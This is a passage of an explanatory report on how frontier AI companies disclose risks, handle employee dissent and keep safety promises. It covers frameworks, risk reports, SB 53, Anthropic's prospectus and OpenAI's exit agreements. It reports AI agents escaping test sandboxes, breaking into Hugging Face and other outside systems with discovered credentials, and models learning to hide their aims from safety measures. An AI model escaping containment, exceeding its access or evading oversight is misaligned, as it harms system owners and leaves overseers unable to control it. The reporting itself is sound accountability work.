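# Disclosure, employee dissent and kept promises at frontier AI companies

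## What outsiders cannot see, and the three practices meant to help

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also train large models. Some laws define these developers by their revenue and the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies to all frontier developers but imposes some duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

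Staff at frontier AI companies know much that outsiders don't, including what data a model learned from, which safety problems came up during development, and how the model scored on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these gaps among the "information asymmetries" that leave policymakers without evidence they need. Outsiders depend on three practices: companies publish documents about their plans and risks, staff speak up when they think those documents are wrong or something dangerous is happening, and companies keep their safety promises or someone catches them when they don't.

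### What stays inside

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside their companies before the public can use them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. During that time, staff test the models and also use them for what Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, call "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's own infrastructure. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research, introduce exploitable flaws into code or poison the data that trains its successor, and customers would not see it happen.

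People disagree about how much this hides at any given moment. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that staff came to learn about new capabilities hardly any earlier than anyone else, because competition pushed companies to release models soon after testing them. Earlier, OpenAI had finished the first, largest stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and had kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months.

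That picture looks out of date for late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they said about control. There is firmer evidence that stronger models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

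Mills's sources also described arguments among staff over whether to release future models and whether to keep training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back. Axios noted in *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) that, under light federal regulation, the companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour by a model.

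### What companies publish and promise

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company ran the evaluations its framework calls for on GPT-5 and added outside tests of deception, offensive hacking and other risks.

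A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies the release of a model and reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI, for example, used one to disclose that its mini and nano models are smaller, faster variants of its flagship.

A risk report is a periodic written argument about how much risk a company's models pose, including models used only inside the company. Anthropic issued one in August 2026 and gave a fuller, private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

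A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. Anthropic made one in September 2026, when it promised stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices. A company that breaks such a promise may lose trust, staff or customers, whereas a public authority can act against a company that breaks a legal duty.

A promise that a company makes about itself can become enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which they write themselves. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

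A company can also publish a policy without following it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, campaigned on this difference. Its *Call on AI Companies* (2025) asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and, as a further step, figures on how many reports they received, the outcomes of those reports and how many people complained of retaliation. Of the six companies in its sample, only OpenAI had published a policy at that point, and none had published outcomes.

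### What staff say, and what may stop them

Internal dissent means staff voicing disagreement with company decisions, whether or not they allege wrongdoing. An engineer who argues in a meeting that the company should stop training larger models is dissenting, even if she doesn't think anyone has broken a rule.

Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The same engineer would be blowing the whistle internally if she told the board that the company had skipped a test its framework requires, and externally if she took the facts to the state's Attorney General. Most people report internally first. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes how external reports usually come about: the organisation punishes or discourages internal reports, the practice gets worse, and eventually someone feels compelled by conscience to go to the press or a government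 agency.

In a dispute, the two sides may disagree about whether to call someone a whistleblower. The AI news outlet Transformer recalled in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that tech companies have sometimes called a source a disgruntled employee when the press wrote "whistleblower". The choice of word matters because the law forbids employers from punishing people for making protected disclosures, and not every complaint qualifies as one.

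Worries about frontier AI don't always involve lawbreaking, since a researcher may believe that a lawful training run is dangerous. California Legislature's *SB 53* partly addresses this. It requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal channel for staff who believe in good faith that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The employer must also send monthly updates on any investigation to the person who made the report, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The act protects covered employees who report such a danger to the Attorney General. It does not protect contractors who report the same facts, because legislators removed them from its whistleblower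 protections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Retaliation is harm done to someone because they raised a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or isolation. Dismissal is the easiest form to recognise, but one insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative to expect "subtle, indirect consequences" instead. A manager who moves a complainant to a less interesting team may leave little evidence for a court to examine.

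People often confuse two kinds of contract that limit speech. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids revealing company information, so a former employee under one may not describe the model now in training. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with public facts, so a former employee under one could not call a published system card misleading. Confidentiality agreements have an ordinary business purpose, but non-disparagement agreements mainly protect a company's reputation, which is one reason OpenAI's exit agreements caused a public row in 2024.

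An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who checks a company's safety claims with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff. Companies also use the label for narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four such assessors in November 2026. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms gave it six weeks on site, let OpenAI decide on any request for more access, and ruled out publishing results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce wrote that this was not comparable to "employee-level" access.

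### The case for openness

The people who work with a model every day may be the first to see that it is dangerous, and while it remains unreleased they may be the only ones. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that whistleblowers in other industries have proved especially useful where one party holds the information and trade secret law keeps others from getting it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a model used only inside a company brings society no direct benefit, but its failures could spill over into society and threaten national security. Outsiders therefore bear some of the risk, which gives them some claim to know about it.

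A company can make a safety promise just as easily whether or not it means to keep it, so outsiders learn little about the company's intentions from the promise alone. They learn more from a record against which they can compare the company's later conduct, and Charnock and colleagues count the creation of such a record among the benefits of disclosure.

Many current claims are too vague for that kind of comparison. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies, wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy the safety methods that work, scientists who gain little from faster progress could help set standards, and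 readers could tell whether an investigation was thorough or went easy on the company.

Scrutiny also finds faults the company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite this in favour of transparency. Strictly, it supports giving outside experts access, which a company could do without publishing anything.

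### The case for secrecy

Some information is dangerous to share because others could misuse it. Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could run the model themselves. A precise description of how a company monitors its models would help attackers avoid the monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use it too. Test results can also be dangerous, since a full transcript of a model giving good advice on planning laboratory work with a pathogen would pass that advice on to readers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives malicious use and commercial sensitivity, for instance about computing power and training, as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety.

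The commercial reason is not purely selfish, because rivals might speed up their own AI research if a company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal AI research. Anthropic made a similar argument when it redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the cuts were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

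Executives also fear that broad protection for whistleblowers would make their companies unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets, and Transformer says they are right to worry. Safety advocates should take one version of this argument seriously. Researchers who expect to read their messages in a newspaper will write fewer blunt ones, and internal dissent depends on blunt messages. That is a good reason to keep drafts and arguments private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results of a finished test.

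A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property may be exactly what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Most of the dispute comes from this overlap, which is large for training methods and for evidence about unreleased models. There is almost no overlap for a whistleblowing policy, which contains procedures and guarantees but no trade secrets, so a company needs some other justification for withholding one.

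For the hard cases, Charnock and colleagues propose giving summaries to the public and details to regulators and trusted third parties. California chose a more closed approach in SB 53, under which companies send summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects to the general drift towards confidential disclosure, arguing that private reports cannot create the trust that public ones can. The objection seems right, but a confidential report may still be worth having if the official who reads it has the power and expertise to act. Everyone else then has to trust the official as well as the company.

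### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

- The companies' own documents are the fullest source, but the companies choose most of what goes into them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most shared information about developers' practices is there because a developer deliberately disclosed it.
- Contracts show what staff signed. Outsiders see few of them, and the wording cannot reveal how many people kept quiet because of it.
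- Statutes set out duties and protections, but a duty on paper is no proof that anyone enforces it.
- Written policies for raising concerns describe a procedure that staff may not know about or trust. One insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable.
- Individual disputes, and the leaks that often go with them, supply detail that no official document contains. Each side has an interest in its own version, however, and OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about the reason.
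- Studies of whistleblowing draw mostly on other industries, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) notes that only a few empirical ones exist at all.
- Scorecards make companies comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for instance, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and tells it to end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Graders see far more of a company's paperwork than of its conduct, so good paperwork can earn a good grade.
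- Checks of particular promises come closest to conduct, but they work only where the promise was specific enough to fail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, which gave critics something definite to hold against the programme of November 2026 in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
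- Reviews by outsiders with inside access rest on the best information of all, and the company under review usually picks the reviewers, sets the limits of their access and can redact what they publish.

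## What the companies publish about their strategy and risks

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents broke out of the environment meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The companies published many of their current statements about strategy and risk in the months after this incident, and several of those statements respond to it directly.

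### What they are trying to build

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect AI to do a growing share of AI research. If AI did all of it, each generation of models would build the next without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This process could move too fast for anyone to supervise, so a company's position on it is a good guide to its strategy.

OpenAI wants automated AI researchers that work under human supervision and help make each new generation safer as well as more capable. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, described this plan in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement, which would lack this supervision, was not happening and that OpenAI should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". He asks governments to develop common ways of measuring progress towards self-improvement and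 of preserving human control, so there is not yet an agreed measure for applying OpenAI's limit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more willing to give dates. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its successor. By September he thought this process was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

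Anthropic gave investors a different emphasis a month later in its share prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI, read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it. At the end of November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. These statements are consistent if Anthropic means to automate most of its research and wants the law to stop everyone before the last step. But readers have to infer this, and someone who read only the essays would get a different idea of how hard the company is pursuing self-improvement.

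Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to know how to control superintelligent systems. The State of AI, a news site, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". OpenAI intends to use AI systems as researchers to help solve the problem, which requires trusting their work before anyone has solved it.

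### When they would slow down

In his September essay, Amodei calls for "pacing the frontier", which he says does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two would now be worthwhile.

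The plan has three steps:

- Each company takes in embedded assessors on a continuing basis. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this coordination to need government support because it is legally difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

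Only the first step, letting evaluators in, binds Anthropic, and it does not by itself slow anything down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop", he wrote, but outsiders cannot observe what the company believes.

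OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, and it has reported doing so several times. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its new caution to the Hugging Face incident and the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra. From 20 September to 1 October the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. During that pause it confirmed that it would not release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It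 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

OpenAI's pause lasted only eleven days, but it gives the company's promise more weight than the wording alone. In a later post, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all frontier developers show adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed capability limits, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal did not specify the limit or what would count as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

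Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the September call. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei within hours. Their quick agreement is weak evidence about what Google would do, because Amodei asked for joint limits in his essay, and an executive can endorse joint limits without accepting any for his own company until the others sign.

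### What frameworks and system cards contain

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

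Reaching a threshold in this framework triggers safeguards but does not forbid a release. The clearest case is Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and in November released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version with the same rating. Most release decisions therefore depend on whether OpenAI's leaders judge the safeguards "sufficient".

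Frameworks also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. The company also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not rely on the computing thresholds in those laws. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its framework first needs to know which document and version applied.

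A system card applies the framework to a particular model and has to support the ratings the company gives it. OpenAI rated its November model GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and High for AI self-improvement. Its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, got the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, but was rated below High for AI self-improvement. A customer or regulator can see from these ratings which model OpenAI believes could speed up AI research. But the ratings are OpenAI's own, and a reader cannot rerun the tests behind them without the same access and safeguards settings.

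A company publishes a card when it releases a model, by which point its staff may have used the model for months. A model that the company shelves may never get a card. Outsiders learned from a press report, which OpenAI then confirmed, that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed the company's standards.

### Risk reports and incident notices

A risk report also covers internal models, so it can include ones that have no system card. Anthropic's August 2026 report has separate sections on automated AI research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In it, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR mostly agreed with that conclusion but was much less satisfied with the argument for it.

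Amodei's September essay cites the report as part of Anthropic's effort to inform the public, and links to the redacted version. Readers get the conclusion and the outline of the reasoning, but cannot tell how much the missing passages would have strengthened or weakened the case. Redactions matter more in a risk report than in a table of test scores, because the report's value lies in how the evidence connects to the conclusion, and removing even a short passage between them can make it much less useful.

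Incident notices are narrower and usually more concrete. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The owners of the affected systems could confirm the events, but only people with the full records can check Anthropic's interpretation of the models' behaviour. Meta has also disclosed incidents, according to eWeek.

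Companies can still largely choose what to announce. Lehane supports a rule that would require prompt written notice to an organisation when a model gets past its security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or data. The rule would not cover an incident that stayed inside the developer's own network. OpenAI lets employees propose public disclosure of such incidents and refers disagreements to its Safety Advisory Group. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped testing environments in at least 80 incidents. Only a handful of incidents are widely known to the public. There may be an innocent explanation for the difference, such as many of the escapes being trivial, but OpenAI's notices alone don't provide enough information to tell.

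### What they disclose about internal models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company moves a model from research to use by employees and then to public release. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the controls.

During research, OpenAI trains models in isolated environments without live internet access. It tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors follow all activity by the most capable research models. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Before giving employees a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use the model with access to the internet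 and company systems. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools.

The document is specific enough to be useful to a critic. OpenAI reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That figure excludes the time a monitor takes to notice a problem. The company also admits that it paused training in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It does not claim that its environments are impossible to break out of.

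Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's direct warning, in its share prospectus, that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work. The people checking the next model might then rely on tools that the previous model had damaged.

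Four days after its safety document, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which gives the history of the company's pretraining loss, a number that bears on internal progress more generally. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. OpenAI tracks the average loss over many tokens of its own code that the model has not seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

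METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is useful evidence of acceleration, and outsiders got it without waiting for a product release. OpenAI published the record to help establish a common measure of progress, which developers could use with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

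It would need work to serve that purpose. Loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so two companies can compare their numbers only if they use the same text and divide it the same way. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurement because they do not have its code. A low loss also does not show what a model will do with its knowledge.

### What investors learn

A company that wants to offer shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, which lists the risks to buyers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

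False statements in this document carry unusual legal risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an untrue statement of an important fact, or over an omission that makes the document misleading. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence. Making a false statement wilfully can also be a crime.

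The State of AI argues that this changed the conditions under which Anthropic discusses extinction. For five years the company had been able to raise the subject with few consequences, and doing so had helped set it apart from its rivals. In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would word the risk. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

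Warnings in a prospectus can be weak evidence despite the company's liability for what it says. A company is much more likely to be sued for leaving a risk out than for including one too many, so lawyers add them freely. Statements about past events, such as the disclosure about four models breaking into outside systems, deserve more weight because an investor could prove them false. The extinction warning is mainly evidence that Anthropic and its advisers thought it unsafe to leave out.

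The risk section and the safety documents mostly agree on substance but differ in emphasis. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models are getting better at evading some safety measures, such as by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The August risk report had called catastrophic risk from misalignment low. Both can be true, since the report assesses July's models and the prospectus describes what may come later. But the warning is a reason to put less trust in the next report that finds the risk low, at least if it relies on the same kind of measurement. Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

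Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing says little about risks to people other than investors, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. His objection applies to prospectuses in general, because securities law exists to protect people who buy shares, so a prospectus covers harm to the public mostly when that harm might cost shareholders money.

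The prospectus gives more detail on who could order a slowdown. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a special share. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. No safety framework includes this information, which matters for any promise that depends on the company's leaders changing their minds.

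SpaceX, which owns xAI, also had to describe AI risks to investors. It warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's chatbot Grok, which is already on sale, carry heightened risks, including explicit content, misinformation, exploitative imagery, and attention from regulators. OpenAI had lawyers working on its listing by September, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that OpenAI's filing would become public before Anthropic set a share price. A public OpenAI prospectus would allow the first direct comparison of how OpenAI and Anthropic describe loss of control when both face the same liability.

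### What a company's own text can prove

A published document proves what a company said and when. If a misaligned model were to corrupt Anthropic's safety research, for example, the company could not plausibly argue that nobody had foreseen it, because the October prospectus describes almost exactly that risk.

A company's admissions are better evidence than its assurances. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that a configuration error had let a research model onto the internet, so the admission is probably true, though it may be incomplete. Its claim that it can stop a model within 35 seconds makes the company look good, so it needs outside testing. A careful reader can also find contradictions between documents without inside access, as Mowshowitz did by comparing the prospectus with Amodei's essays.

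Stated intentions are the weakest kind of disclosure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be modeled on the safety cases used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which are full, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". The paper shows that OpenAI thinks such documentation should exist, but not how close its own documentation comes to that standard.

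### Too much reassurance or too much alarm

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October 2026 to accuse him of an "alarmist approach". According to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026), Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about how AI can defend against the threats Amodei describes.

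Others think the alarm helps Anthropic. Trent calls existential risk the company's marketing department and regards pacing as a moat that protects a leading company from competitors. Quartz had already read Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, attacks the warnings on technical grounds. He says an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out, and that millions of software developers use such agents without fearing a revolt. His description is fair, but a simple loop can still carry out a dangerous plan if the model suggests one, and OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face.

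Moreno and Trent also disagree more than it first appears, because the warnings are poor marketing if they frighten investors and the public away from AI, as Moreno fears. Securities law is part of the answer to Moreno's question, since a company that believed in the danger and left it out of its prospectus would risk lawsuits. Amodei answers the rest by arguing that several companies and countries can build powerful AI anyway, so a careful company at the front reduces the total risk by setting an example that others copy. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha defends Amodei's sincerity and describes him as someone who feels obliged to say what he thinks is coming. But Amodei could be sincere and still be wrong, and his argument recommends what Anthropic would want to do for commercial reasons.

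The opposite complaint is that the companies are too reassuring. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) objects to Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wants a pause as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic outcome more than he argues for it. This seems to be the strongest objection to the November essay, because the case against a pause depends on how long alignment will take. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* makes a more serious allegation, that Anthropic is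 less frank about extinction with government officials than in public. The allegation concerns private meetings, so published documents cannot confirm or refute it.

Dean Ball, speaking for OpenAI, called for measurement, monitoring and transparency rather than alarmism or complacency. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that some alarm is still warranted. The wording of a warning doesn't show whether it is sincere or a sales pitch, so what a company gives up is a better test. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. OpenAI shelved a finished model, and Constantin reports that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

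## Contracts that limit what staff can say

Former employees often know whether a company's public account of its safety work is accurate, because they saw the work, and they can say so without risking their jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise it. The practice became public after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper then obtained hundreds of pages of documents and described them in Vox.

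### OpenAI's exit agreements

The main document was a "general release", a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's version added promises that had little to do with such claims. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the important ones. Signers could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and the ban had no end date. Accuracy was no clear defence, because a true statement can still be disparaging. Signers also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain why they weren't criticising the company. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

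Companies usually offer something new, such as severance money, in exchange for a promise like this, but OpenAI offered equity that people had already earned. Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity, a stake in the company that "vests" once the employee has worked long enough. Staff assumed that vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars, was theirs, like salary they had already been paid. But OpenAI told departing staff in a separation letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it, and in two cases Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

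*OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes a conversation with someone who drafts such agreements for a living and got in touch to defend OpenAI's as mostly standard. This person thought that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but would not defend the seven-day deadline or the use of a release of claims to impose lifelong silence. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

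### How the threat worked without OpenAI carrying it out

OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Christian reports in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company* that when the company was asked whether this was a change of policy, it would say only that its statement "reflects reality". The statement may well be true, but a threat to cancel equity can keep staff quiet even if it is never carried out.

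Suppose an employee receives a long and unusual contract after she resigns and has a week to find a lawyer who can explain it. Her equity is worth $2 million, and she sees a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel it if she didn't sign. Refusing then costs her $200,000 on average, and in return she keeps the right to make criticisms she may not have in mind yet. She signs, so OpenAI has no reason to cancel her equity and no cancellation goes on its record. Colleagues who don't know about the contract take her silence to mean that she has no serious complaints, and they will face the same contract when they leave.

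OpenAI also threatened to stop former employees who refused to sign from selling their equity. Nobody can sell shares in a private company on the stock market, so OpenAI staff had to wait for occasional "tender offers", sales that the company arranges and controls. When one former employee refused the first document and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped mentioning cancellation and told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers. He would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it. OpenAI later told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked. As Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI did not say whether it mattered what they had signed.

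Kokotajlo believed he was giving up a fortune when he refused to sign the agreement. Mowshowitz describes him as the first person to refuse. That may be slightly too strong, since the LessWrong post lists three others, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who were free of the agreement because they had either declined it or never received it. Vox found that most people gave in and signed.

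### Altman's account and the documents

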